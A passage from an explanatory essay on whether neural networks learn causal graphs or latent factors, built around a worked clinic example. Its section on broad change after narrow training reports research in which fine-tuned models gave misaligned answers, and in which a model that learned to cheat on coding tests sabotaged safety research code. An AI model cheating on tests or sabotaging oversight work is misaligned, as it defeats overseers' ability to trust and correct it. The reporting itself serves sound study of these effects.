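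To prove the conjecture, they would have to trace the facts in the training text and show that those facts were the best answers by the training measure. They concede that this is "arguably infeasible". They could, however, test whether models give the right answers. A model that only recites should do badly when the causes and effects are invented, because it has nothing to recite. They gave several models short causal chains, some about real things (rising temperatures, melting poles, rising seas) and some about made-up ones called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and asked whether one thing caused another.

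GPT-3 got 5 of the 15 questions right. GPT-4 got 13, including all six about made-up things. Its two errors were on questions about real things, where Zečević and colleagues think it brought in outside assumptions. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it got all 15 right. GPT-4 still did badly at reproducing known causal graphs, a task that needed only recall. This pattern is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the parrot conjecture.

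This evidence is still weak. On a separate set of 20 questions about chains of lettered variables, GPT-4 scored 100% where GPT-3 had scored 45%, but an earlier version of the study was already online and GPT-4 may have trained on it. Worked examples can also raise scores without any reasoning. In some set-ups, two weaker models given such examples gave the same answer to every question, and always answering "yes" would score 75% on the lettered chains. All of these models are now several generations old, so their scores provide little evidence about current ones.

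The questions were also easy. Given that A causes B and B causes C, a model can infer that A causes C by following a common pattern of words, and none of the questions required it to distinguish observing a value from setting it. A harder version would describe the clinic under invented names, give the strengths of the arrows, and ask for sick leave both among patients found with B = −2 and after do(B = −2). A model could not get the correct answers, −1.28 and −0.78 respectively, by reciting causal facts.

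People who expect larger models to learn causation from text point out that most human scientific knowledge also comes from reading, and that few people who believe the moon causes tides have checked. Text also contains general lessons that a model could apply to new cases, such as that correlation is not causation and that causes come before effects. Sceptics answer that children spend years experimenting, by dropping things and testing their parents' limits, and bring this experience to what they read. Some sceptics accept that a model will learn to talk sensibly about causes but doubt that it will use that knowledge when it forecasts or acts.

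That last doubt seems the most serious. A model could learn both that the drug has no effect on sick leave and that low inflammation goes with short leave, since each helps to predict some of the text. Learning both doesn't determine which one it uses for a particular forecast.

### Records from more than one place

Even without reports of experiments, records from different places can narrow down the graph. Suppose a second clinic is in a region where an allergy makes inflammation vary more. The allergy is unrelated to the infection and doesn't directly affect pain or sick leave. It raises the variance of A from 1 to 2.

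If the graph account is right, the mechanisms for pain and sick leave are the same in both regions, so average sick leave still rises by 0.64 for each unit of inflammation. If the factor account is right, much of the inflammation in the new region is not a sign of infection. The covariance of inflammation (A) and sick leave (Y), a measure of how far they vary together, is still 0.64, but the variance of A has doubled, so sick leave rises by only 0.64/2 = 0.32 per unit. The clinics can therefore find out which doctor is right by comparing the slopes in the two regions, without giving anyone a drug.

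This works only if the network can identify which clinic a record came from. Critics of scaling (training ever larger models on ever more data) illustrate the problem with shorts and ice cream. People wear shorts and buy ice cream on sunny days, so shorts predict ice cream, but they predict it better in some climates than in others. A model without data on the weather or location can learn only one strength for the link, which will be right only in places as sunny as the average of its training data. Adding records from more places changes that average, but the model will still be wrong in places that differ from it.

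The usual reply is that a deep network can infer variables missing from its data. For example, sunscreen purchases or street names would reveal a lot about the weather. Critics respond that, without labels or interventions, the network cannot check whether it has inferred the right hidden variable. This worry is reasonable for a table with three columns. It is less pressing for web text, which contains many clues about its source and author, although these clues don't replace knowing what an intervention changed.

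A more optimistic argument is that compression should lead models to use the true causes as they improve, but training may take a long time to find the more compact explanation, if it ever does. A larger model has to account for shorts, ice cream, sunscreen and many other things at once, and a single fact about the weather does this more compactly than hundreds of separate correlations. The networks trained on Waterbirds, however, relied on the background even though it didn't match the bird in some of their training pictures.

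### Learning how to experiment

An agent may not need to know the causal graph in advance if it knows how to discover it. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely by imitation. The training examples showed an expert working on systems of five variables, A to E, each with a different causal graph. The expert first set each variable in turn to see its effects, then received a target variable and chose the intervention that would raise it most.

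D had no direct or indirect effect on E in any of the training examples. Lampinen and colleagues then gave the agent new systems in which D was the strongest influence on E, and asked it to raise E. The agent ran its experiments, found the new link and used it, earning close to the best possible reward.

The agent could also have earned some reward by repeating the action that had produced the highest value of E, or by choosing the variable most correlated with E. Its choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched these shortcuts. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered at a time, it also learned to experiment on only the relevant ones, even when it had never seen that combination before.

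The result doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, and follow-up experiments confirmed that the agent had to intervene in each new system itself, not just observe it. The training data weren't purely observational either, because they showed an expert's interventions and their effects. The learner was "passive" in the sense that it chose none of its training examples. The argument from passive data conflates this with another sense of the word, in which nobody intervened at all.

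In the clinic example, an agent that had studied many drug trials, all on other diseases, could still learn to give the anti-inflammatory to some patients and not to others, and then see whether sick leave changes. Before running this trial, it would have no better idea than the two doctors whether sick leave would change. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, trained only to predict the next word, could extend an experimental strategy to new cases when its prompt contained examples with explanations. This matters for language-model agents that can run code or use tools, but a model that only makes forecasts from a fixed record cannot experiment.

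### What training favours besides fit

The second premise, that training rewards only fit, is true of the score that training optimizes. But when many solutions have the same score, the design of the network and the training method affect which one training reaches.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this with a tiny artificial language. A string belongs to the language if it has equal numbers of a's and b's and no a follows a b. They trained transformers on such strings and then gave them openings that broke the second rule, such as "abaa". The training data doesn't determine how to continue these openings, but the trained transformers produced strings with equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with 0% before training.

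Reizinger and colleagues also trained one model with extra examples that encouraged this behaviour and another with examples that discouraged it. All three kinds of model reached the same minimal error on ordinary strings, but they followed the rule at very different rates on broken ones. The 43.7% therefore comes from a bias of the learner, not from how well the model fits ordinary strings.

A learner's biases do select among the graphs, but not necessarily well. One such bias is the tendency to rely on whichever cue is easiest to extract, which often leads to shortcuts.

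### Graphs read off trained transformers

Another approach is to generate data from a known graph, train a network on it and look for the graph inside the network. A transformer predicts each item in a sequence from the earlier ones, and its attention weights determine how much each earlier item contributes. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) trained a transformer on sequences in which each position depended on at most one earlier position. The pattern of dependence was the same in every sequence, but the probabilities of each symbol given the one it depended on were new in each sequence. To predict well, the transformer had to learn the fixed pattern and use it to estimate the new probabilities.

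The first layer's attention weights between positions converged to the graph, with high values where there was an arrow and low values elsewhere. Nichani and colleagues proved that this must happen in a simplified two-layer transformer. Early in training, the gradient on each attention weight depends on the mutual information between two positions, which is how much one reveals about the other. Information can only be lost as it passes along a chain, so a position shares the most information with its direct cause, and the weight between them grows fastest.

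The set-up, though, fixes the directions of the arrows. Nichani and colleagues allowed arrows only from earlier positions to later ones, and the transformer could attend only backwards. In the simplest case, where each symbol depends on the one just before it, "learning the graph" means attending to the previous symbol. Suppose the clinic's records always listed sick leave first, then pain, then inflammation. A transformer trained on them could attend only from inflammation back to sick leave, regardless of which causes which in the patients. Mohammadpour and Franke shuffled the order of their symbols to avoid this problem. Mutual information also measures association, so a hidden cause of two positions would presumably strengthen the attention between them as well.

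Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, extended the idea to several variables measured repeatedly over time. They trained transformers to forecast the next values from a window of past ones, then measured how sensitive each forecast was to each past value. They built a graph from these sensitivities by treating a set number of the strongest influences on each variable as its direct causes.

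In deep transformers, attention weights revealed little about the causal graph, because each layer mixes information from many positions before passing it to the next. The study therefore didn't rely on them. Attention weights were much more accurate in transformers with a single layer.

Their justification is a theorem. Where forecasts have bell-shaped errors of constant size, it reduces to a simple rule: an earlier value is a direct cause if and only if the average squared slope of the best forecast with respect to it is greater than zero. The rule depends on four assumptions:

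- No hidden influence creates a link between a variable and something that does not cause it.
- Causes take at least one time step to act.
- The window of past values is long enough to include every direct cause.
- Effects do not cancel exactly.

The clinic example shows why the assumption about hidden influences matters. If the staff measure inflammation and pain one week and sick leave the next, the best forecast is still 0.39A + 0.39B. Each squared slope is about 0.15, so the method draws arrows from inflammation and pain to sick leave. Both arrows are correct if the first doctor is right, but false if the infection causes all three, even though the network and its slopes are the same in either case.

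The theorem would also apply to any other model that forecasts as well as possible, so "inherently" in the title is too strong. When time fixes the direction of every arrow and there are no misleading hidden causes, anything that improves the forecast is a cause, and a model that forecasts well will find it. The transformer's advantage is that it still forecasts well in difficult conditions. In simulations with many variables, long delays or nonlinear relationships, Wang and colleagues recovered the graphs more accurately than with established methods, and accuracy kept rising with more data. On simple linear systems, the older methods needed less data.

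Accuracy fell as the researchers added hidden variables, and false links appeared in the transformers' graphs. Accuracy recovered substantially when Wang and colleagues passed the transformer's graph to an older statistical method designed for hidden causes. Labeling each stretch of data with the set of conditions it came from also helped the transformer learn from fewer examples, as the comparison of two clinics would suggest.

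Even a perfectly recovered graph would leave the harder requirements untested. Wang and colleagues inferred the graph from the network's sensitivity to its inputs. They did not test whether the network could predict the effect of setting a variable, or whether its other forecasts stayed correct when one mechanism changed. A transformer can be sensitive to all the right inputs and still be unable to represent the difference between observing a low reading and lowering it with a drug. The design also has no explicit way to model hidden variables, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

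## Latent factors

A network uses a latent factor when it combines several observations into an estimate of something unobserved and makes its forecasts from that estimate. Statisticians describe the simplest case with the one-factor model, in which a single hidden quantity Z accounts for all the correlations among the observed quantities X₁, X₂ and so on:

Xⱼ = λⱼZ + noiseⱼ

The loading λⱼ is the amount by which Xⱼ rises when Z rises by one unit. The noise terms are unrelated to Z and to one another. If Z and every Xⱼ are standardised, the correlation between Xᵢ and Xⱼ is λᵢλⱼ. In the clinic, all three loadings are 0.8.

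The clinic's three correlations are too few to test this model. With four observed quantities there are six correlations and only four loadings, and the model then requires that

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃

since each product equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. If the clinic also recorded body temperature and these products differed by more than chance allows, a single hidden severity could not be the whole explanation.

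To estimate severity from inflammation and pain, a forecaster weights each reading by its loading divided by its noise variance, then shrinks the result towards the average because the readings are noisy. For the clinic, each weight is

(0.8/0.36) / (1 + 2 × 0.64/0.36) = 0.488

As in the clinic's two-line network, estimating H = 0.488(A + B) and then forecasting 0.8H is the same calculation as the direct rule, so you can't tell from a single output whether the network estimates the latent factor H or applies the direct rule.

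### One estimate, several forecasts

Suppose the clinic also wants to forecast return visits, W, which depend on severity with a loading of 0.6. The best forecast is 0.6H, or 0.29A + 0.29B. A network could compute H once and use it for both forecasts, or it could use a separate rule for each. The two designs still give the same answers on the old kind of records.

They differ when the clinic retrains the network on only one task. Suppose the clinic buys a cheaper inflammation meter, which adds random error with a variance of 1. The inflammation reading is then a poorer sign of severity, and the best forecast of sick leave is 0.14A + 0.55B. The clinic retrains the network to predict sick leave using the new meter's readings, but it has no new figures for return visits.

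If both forecasts go through H, training can change the balance between inflammation and pain only by changing H. The forecast of return visits then also shifts towards pain, as it should (the ideal is 0.11A + 0.41B), without any new examples of return visits. Its overall size may be somewhat off, because training could also have changed the 0.8. If the model used two separate rules, the forecast of return visits would stay at 0.29A + 0.29B.

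The sign of a latent factor is therefore that the model reuses one estimate across several predictions. Changing that estimate, by retraining or by hand, should move all the predictions that depend on it, in proportion to their loadings. But reuse doesn't prove that H corresponds to anything in the patients, because a network might reuse a sum just because it is convenient.

### Is a factor a cause?

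The equation for Xⱼ looks causal, with Z on the right and its apparent effect on the left. Sceptics reply that a latent variable model is only a way of writing down the probabilities of the observations:

p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x | z) dz

In this formula, z need not exist outside the model. For example, some image generators start from hidden variables that are random noise. Even when z is a meaningful summary, it need not be a cause. A ball's centre of mass is determined by the positions of its particles and helps predict where the ball will go, but it doesn't cause the particles to move.

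The statistician Brian Everitt made a similar complaint about psychology in 1984, in a passage that *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) reproduces. He wrote that investigators name a factor, such as verbal ability, and then treat it as a thing in its own right, when its empirical content is only the correlations among certain tests. He allowed that a latent variable may stand in for a construct from a scientific theory.

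Hidden variables are often what produced the data. When a camera films a moving object, the object's position and orientation determine the pixels. The hidden variables also include the object's velocity, which a single frame does not show, so they predict later frames better than the pixels of one frame do.

Both sides have chosen examples that suit them. We can't tell from the formula which view fits a given case, but we can tell from an intervention. If severity is a real infection, an antibiotic that lowers Z by one unit lowers inflammation, pain and sick leave by 0.8 each. If Z is only an average of the three, it can't be treated separately from them, and a drug that lowers inflammation would lower the average without changing pain or sick leave. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) gives an everyday example of each kind.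 Several poor thermometers agree because the temperature affects them all. An economic index summarises the performance of many companies but doesn't cause it.

The best-known dispute over whether a latent factor explains a set of correlations is about intelligence. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a single factor, general intelligence or *g*. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) showed that the correlations could arise without such a factor. In its model, abilities help each other grow. For example, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient.

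They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Every ability had its own limit K, drawn independently of the person's other limits, and every ability gave each of the others a small boost of strength 0.05. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + 0.05 × (sum of the person's other abilities)

The abilities ended up correlated at close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. The algebra shows why. Solving the 16 equations together gives

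xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2S)/1.05

where S is the sum of the person's 16 limits. Every ability contains the same 0.2S, which produces a correlation of 0.51. S plays the part of a factor in the data, but it is a total of 16 unrelated quantities. One person may have a high S because of an excellent memory and another because of a gift for language.

In another simulation, van der Maas and colleagues removed the boosts and correlated the limits at 0.5, as a *g* theorist would, and the results looked almost the same. When all the boosts are equal, the network and a factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same correlations, so the requirement on products of correlations can't distinguish them either. Other networks, such as one in which the abilities help each other around a circle, can be distinguished because no factor model is equivalent to them.

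Interventions would again give different results in a network and a factor model. In the simulated network, raising one ability's limit by 1 raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the other 15 by 0.19. In a pure factor model, training one ability doesn't change the others. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, the evidence is against schooling acting directly on a general trait. If *g* is a cause, that counts against schooling as a way to raise it. If there is only a network, this result is expected, because schooling can act only on particular abilities, which may then improve others.

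Measurements over time offer some further evidence. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. The network model fit these changes better than the *g* model. The study was observational, so a third influence, such as good teaching, might account for part of the pattern.

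One objection to the network account is that *g* appears to be stable from the age of three, whereas correlations that come from abilities helping one another should build up through childhood. Van der Maas and colleagues reject the premise of a related objection about how well a single factor fits, and they think that several explanations, including a central role for working memory, may be true together. That seems sensible, since abilities can have a common cause and also affect one another.

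The same doubt applies to a trained network whose internal quantities rise and fall together. They may all depend on one earlier estimate, or some may directly affect others. Unlike the psychologist, the researcher can change one quantity and see whether the others change.

### When another model must contain the same factor

Both doctors' accounts fit the clinic's records, but only one contains a severity. Under what conditions would every model that fits have to contain it? Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, answer this for two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is "natural" over them if it meets two conditions:

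- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). This is screening off.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H measures the remaining uncertainty in bits and ε is small.

The steady temperature of a gas is an example of a latent factor. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about a distant one.

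Suppose two forecasters, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them differently. If Alice's latent variable is natural, then it is a function of any variable Bob has that mediates between X₁ and X₂. This is because Alice's variable can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and the two share information only through Bob's mediator, so the mediator must contain the information in Alice's variable.

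The converse also holds. X₁ is trivially a mediator, because nothing about X₁ remains to be explained once it is known. The same is true of X₂, so Bob could use either as his latent variable. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent variable Bob might choose, she needs one that can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example with a neural network. Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob predicts them equally well with a large network. The first batch of a hundred rolls and the second batch of a hundred each reveal the bias fairly well. If a researcher finds activations in Bob's network that mediate between the two batches, those activations must approximately encode the bias. If each batch alone also determines the activations, they encode almost nothing else.

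Severity in the clinic mediates between inflammation and pain, but it is not natural over them because inflammation alone leaves 36% of the variance in severity unexplained. This is why the first doctor can do without it. Suppose the clinic had two batches of 100 signs, each sign as informative as inflammation and with its own noise. Either batch alone would give the severity to within about 0.07 of a standard deviation, and any model with a mediator between the batches would have to carry that information.

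The theorems allow for small failures of the two conditions. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often in the first batch nearly always does so in the second, so knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first. (A fair flip carries 1 bit.) By the theorem, knowing the bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

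Many pairs of observations, however, have no natural latent. An exact one exists only when some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and nothing else connects X₁ and X₂. The guarantee can also fail when the two forecasters agree only approximately, and a trained network never matches another forecaster's predictions exactly. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes natural latents as building blocks and predicts that everyday concepts such as "car" will need more complicated structures.

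Trivial mediators are the theorem's most serious limit for determining what a network uses. A network's raw input from the first batch satisfies the theorem and encodes the bias, in the sense that someone could calculate the bias from it, but the network might never do that calculation. The theorem therefore implies that the information must be present, but experiments are needed to show whether the network reuses an estimate of the bias.

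### A common cause inside tiny transformers

Mohammadpour and Franke ran such an experiment on their 45 small transformers, and the models' predictions showed the screening off that a common cause implies. The data came from three contexts. Each had its own six symbols, two for the cause (plus and minus) and two for each of its two effects. An effect matched the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context.

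In the 0.8 context, if one effect is observed and it is plus, the cause is 80% likely to be plus. Two pluses raise this to 94%, while one plus and one minus leave it at 50%. Bayes's rule is simplest here in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of plus to the probability of minus. Each observed effect adds or subtracts the same amount, log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so a forecaster only needs to sum these amounts.

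To test whether the networks had learned a general method, the researchers held some combinations out of training. In one context, a network never had to predict the cause after seeing both effects, and the researchers hid the cause whenever it came last. They did this for each context in turn, with 15 random starting points. A network that had only memorised an answer for each combination would have no answer for the held-out ones. The trained networks' error on these combinations was about ten times their overall error, but still far below that of a random baseline.

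In the networks, the activations for each symbol had one part that indicated its variable and another that indicated plus or minus. Only one attention layer in each network was useful, and it roughly averaged the two symbols seen so far. After this, a single direction in the activations represented the belief about the cause. The activation along that direction took three values: positive, negative, or zero when the effects disagreed.

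Two pluses are stronger evidence than one, but averaging them gives the same result as a single plus. The networks' last step makes up for this by rescaling the activations to a standard size before the output. When a network has received two different effects, the parts of the activations that identify the variables partly cancel. This makes the activations smaller overall, so the rescaling enlarges what remains, including the belief, and the output reflects the stronger evidence.

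The shrinkage on held-out combinations was only 67% of that in the other contexts, so the networks' log-odds for the cause had the right sign but fell short of the correct value. The networks apply the same method to the new cases, but less precisely.

This belief direction is what Mohammadpour and Franke shifted to test the networks against Bayes's rule. If q is the probability that the cause is plus, and an effect matches it with probability p, the effect still to come should be plus with probability

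pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The networks came closest to this where the cause and effects were most strongly linked. After the networks had seen two effects, the same push also moved the prediction of the cause further, by about the amount the rescaling implies. So the networks use one internal quantity for more than one prediction, in the right proportions, as reuse requires.

The cause in this experiment was hidden only part of the time. It had its own symbols, and the networks learned to predict them in most of the training examples. Severity in the clinic example would be harder to learn because no record contains it. As a next step, Mohammadpour and Franke propose studying causes that are never observed. They do not claim that their results carry over to large models.

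### Belief states

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) summarises other experiments, in which Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. In such a model, an unseen state changes at random from step to step and affects which symbol comes out. The best predictor keeps a belief state, a list of probabilities for the possible hidden states given the symbols so far. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state.

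Shai and colleagues found that they could recover this belief from the transformers' activations with a linear formula, even though the networks had been trained only to predict the next symbol. The recovered beliefs formed the same pattern in the triangle as the correct ones. Mohammadpour and Franke point out that such studies have tested networks on cases like those in training, and have not always altered the belief to see whether the predictions change accordingly.

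Cagnetta and Acevedo studied hidden variables that last for different lengths of time, using 32-symbol sentences generated from a tree. One symbol at the top becomes a pair, each of those becomes another pair, and so on for five levels, with only the bottom level visible. Hidden symbols near the top therefore affect long stretches of the sentence. In a transformer trained on these sentences, the first layer encoded the symbols one level above the visible ones, and the second layer encoded those two levels above. From the third layer on, layers matched levels less neatly.

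Once a layer had inferred a hidden symbol, it kept encoding that symbol until the end of the stretch the symbol governed. This made activations at distant positions similar, and the persistent encoding accounted for 55% to 95% of the similarity in the layer that Cagnetta and Acevedo examined most closely. The language model Gemma 2 9B had a similar pattern on ordinary text, with features lasting longer in deeper layers.

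For Gemma, nobody knows the true hidden variables, so the researchers used features extracted from its activations as substitutes. Removing the persistent features reduced the resemblance between distant positions, but that is close to what arithmetic requires. They measured what the activations contain, independently of its effect on the output. A topic that persists in the activations could be a factor behind many predictions, or it could be a record that later layers barely use. (Whether language models infer a hidden graph behind a list of words is disputed for similar reasons.)

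### Broad change after narrow training

Some of the most striking evidence of shared factors in large models came from retraining. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. All the examples were about code.

If the model had learned only a direct correlation between coding requests and flawed code, its other answers should have changed little, except where a question resembled a coding request. Suppose instead that its answers on every subject depend on a shared factor, its estimate of what sort of character is speaking. Secretly flawed code is a sign of a malicious or careless speaker, so training could make such code more likely by shifting that estimate. The other answers would then shift too, as the forecast of return visits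 did after the clinic retrained its model on sick leave.

The retrained model gave misaligned answers (for example, that AI should enslave humans) to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. On a wider set of questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a better measure of how broad the change was.

In the most useful comparison, the code was still flawed, but the user asked for insecure code for a class on security. A model trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers. The request gives another explanation for the flawed code, as the drug does for a low inflammation reading, so the code is no longer evidence about the speaker. This result is hard to explain if the training strengthened only a habit of writing flawed code.

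In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, OpenAI researchers looked for the factor itself. They split the model's activations into many features and compared them before and after the harmful training. One feature, which they called "toxic persona", was most active on text by or about morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the retrained models reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to realign a retrained model.

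The suppression result is stronger evidence than the strengthening one. Pushing a model hard towards villainous text might produce bad answers even if the narrow training didn't work through that feature. But if removing the same feature repairs a model trained only on flawed code, the training changed the model at least partly through that feature.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect more cleanly in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad advice, such as poor medical advice. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. They could also cause it with a change to the network that only adds multiples of one direction to the activations. In a companion study, they took a direction from one misaligned model and removed it from the activations of models trained on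 different data, which reduced misalignment in those models too.

The effect also appeared without any deliberately harmful examples. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests also tried to sabotage safety research code in 12% of trials. When the training prompts described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This agrees with the security class comparison, since permission changes what cheating implies about the cheater.

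At least some of these findings have other possible explanations. For example, harmful training might simply wear away a model's earlier safety training. Betley and colleagues tested this with a model trained to comply with harmful requests. It complied with such requests far more often than the insecure-code model did, but gave fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

Direct correlations clearly play some part, and can evidently switch a shared factor on. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model trained to continue lists of numbers with numbers that have sinister associations gave misaligned answers mainly when a question had the same format as its training examples. When they trained a model to write flawed code only after a trigger phrase, its misaligned answers on other subjects also depended on the phrase.

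There may also be no single persona. Deceit, contempt and recklessness may each make the others more likely because they occur together in the training text, much as the simulated abilities supported one another. Training a model to show one of these traits would then strengthen the others. A direction that summarises the traits would still control them all at once. The reported experiments mostly changed this summary direction, but to separate these accounts, researchers would need to change one trait at a time inside the model and check whether the others change too.

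In a companion study, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found both kinds of change within one model. They restricted the harmful training to nine small additions to the network, each confined to a single direction. Six contributed to general misalignment, and two mainly affected answers about the training data's subject.

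## Which relationship survives which change

Most changes alter only one mechanism. The clinic's drug, for instance, changed only what determined patients' inflammation. Three more changes, each to a different part of the clinic example, break different relationships. All three assume the second doctor's version, where a hidden infection causes inflammation, pain and sick leave.

### An epidemic, a questionnaire and a law

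An epidemic raises the average severity of infection from 0 to 1, but an infection of any given severity has the same effects as before. Average inflammation, pain and sick leave each rise by 0.8. The rule predicts that sick leave will rise by only 0.39 × 0.8 + 0.39 × 0.8 = 0.62, which underestimates it by about 0.7 days per patient.

The rule's forecasts are too low on average because it still shrinks them towards the old average. A factor model stores the average severity as a separate number, and the clinic can calculate its new value before anyone returns from sick leave by dividing the average inflammation (0.8) by the loading (0.8), which gives 1. Using this value raises every forecast by 0.18, which makes the average correct again. This assumes that the inflammation meter hasn't started to read too high, but pain has also risen, which a faulty meter would not explain.

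Now suppose there is no epidemic, but the clinic replaces its pain questionnaire with a meaningless one. The new scores have the same average and spread as the old ones but are unrelated to pain. The rule still gives them a weight of 0.39, and its error variance rises from 0.50 to 0.81. Deleting the pain term lowers it only to 0.65, because inflammation should have more weight when it is the only evidence. Refitting the rule to inflammation alone gives 0.64A, with an error variance of 0.59. Setting pain's loading to 0 in a factor model gives the same formula. The clinic could notice the problem without sick leave records, since inflammation and pain scores would stop correlating, but it would need another sign, such as temperature, to find out which of the two had failed.

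Finally, a law brings everyone's leave closer to a standard length and so halves the effect of severity:

Y = 0.4Z + noise

This change can't be detected from the symptoms. The rule forecasts 0.78 for a patient with A = 1 and B = 1, but such patients now average 0.39. The rule is now no more accurate than forecasting the average for everybody (both have an error variance of 0.52, although 0.40 is possible). A forecaster who measured severity directly but still multiplied it by 0.8 would do no better.

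Every old predictor is wrong, but the factor model needs only one number changed, from 0.8 to 0.4. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) describes a common hope in causal machine learning, that settings differ in only a few mechanisms and a model with the right causal structure can adapt by relearning just those. This makes little difference with two cues, but with fifty the clinic could refit one number instead of fifty weights. It could also halve all fifty weights at once, but only if it knew that the law had changed leave and not the symptoms.

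The table adds the drug and compares the rule in the two doctors' worlds. In the first doctor's world, inflammation and pain cause sick leave, and "sicker" patients are those with more inflammation.

| Change | Direct correlation (cues are signs of infection) | Causal graph (cues cause sick leave) | Latent factor (number to change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug sets inflammation to −2 | Wrong: −0.78, truth 0 | Right | Inflammation's loading, to 0 |
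| Patients arrive sicker | Too low: 0.62, truth 0.80 | Right | Average severity, to 1 |
| Pain scores become meaningless | Error 0.81, could be 0.59 | Error 0.81, could be 0.59 | Pain's loading, to 0 |
| Law halves the effects on leave | Weights twice too large | Weights twice too large | Effect of severity on leave, to 0.4 |

### What direct causes guarantee

The rule survives two of the changes in the first doctor's world because its inputs are all the direct causes of sick leave. This is an instance of the invariance claim. The probability of a target given all its direct causes, P(Y | direct causes of Y), stays the same in every setting as long as the target's own mechanism is unchanged.

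A stronger result is that the predictor matching the target's mechanism has the smallest possible worst-case error over all interventions on the other variables. In the first doctor's world, 0.39A + 0.39B has an error variance of 0.50 whatever anyone does to inflammation or pain, because only the noise in Y remains. The forecast 0.64A does almost as well on the old records, but if a painkiller sets pain to b, the forecast's mean squared error becomes 0.56 + 0.15b², which has no upper limit.

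*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction* (2024) describes a proposal from medical researchers to apply this claim by choosing only predictors that cause the outcome and excluding its consequences.

But the guarantee requires that the target's mechanism stay the same and that the data contain every direct cause. The law changes the mechanism. The meaningless questionnaire leaves it intact but hides one of its inputs. In the infection world, the data contain no direct causes, so a forecaster restricted to recorded causes would have to predict the average for everyone and would miss the epidemic.

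When the cues are effects of the target and only the target's distribution shifts, P(cues | target) stays the same. Suppose a test detects 90% of infections and gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. If 2% of people are infected, a positive result means a 27% chance of infection. In an outbreak that infects 20%, it means 82%. The test's detection and false alarm rates haven't changed, so a doctor who knows the new infection rate can correct the forecast with Bayes's rule. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes both this case and the one where the cues are causes and only their distribution shifts, which leaves P(target | cues) stable.

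If a hidden variable affects both the cues and the target, a change in that variable can alter both of these probabilities at once, as the epidemic does. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues explain why in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*. A forecast from the cues averages over the possible values of the hidden variable, with weights that depend on how common each value is.

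Even where the guarantee holds, it promises a stable error and not a small one. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work through an example loosely based on skin cancer. The target has two causes and two symptoms:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + noise

X₄ = Y + noise

Each noise term has variance 1. In the new setting, both causes and the first symptom (X₃) shift up by t, while the second symptom (X₄) keeps its old relationship to Y.

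| Inputs | Error in the new setting |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the unshifted symptom | 1/2 |
| Everything | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The formula that uses all the variables averages three estimates of Y, so a shift of t in one symptom moves the forecast by t/3. It predicts better than the causes alone until t reaches about 2.4 standard deviations of the noise. For large shifts, the best choice is the causes plus the unshifted symptom, because adding that symptom halves the error and the shift doesn't affect it.

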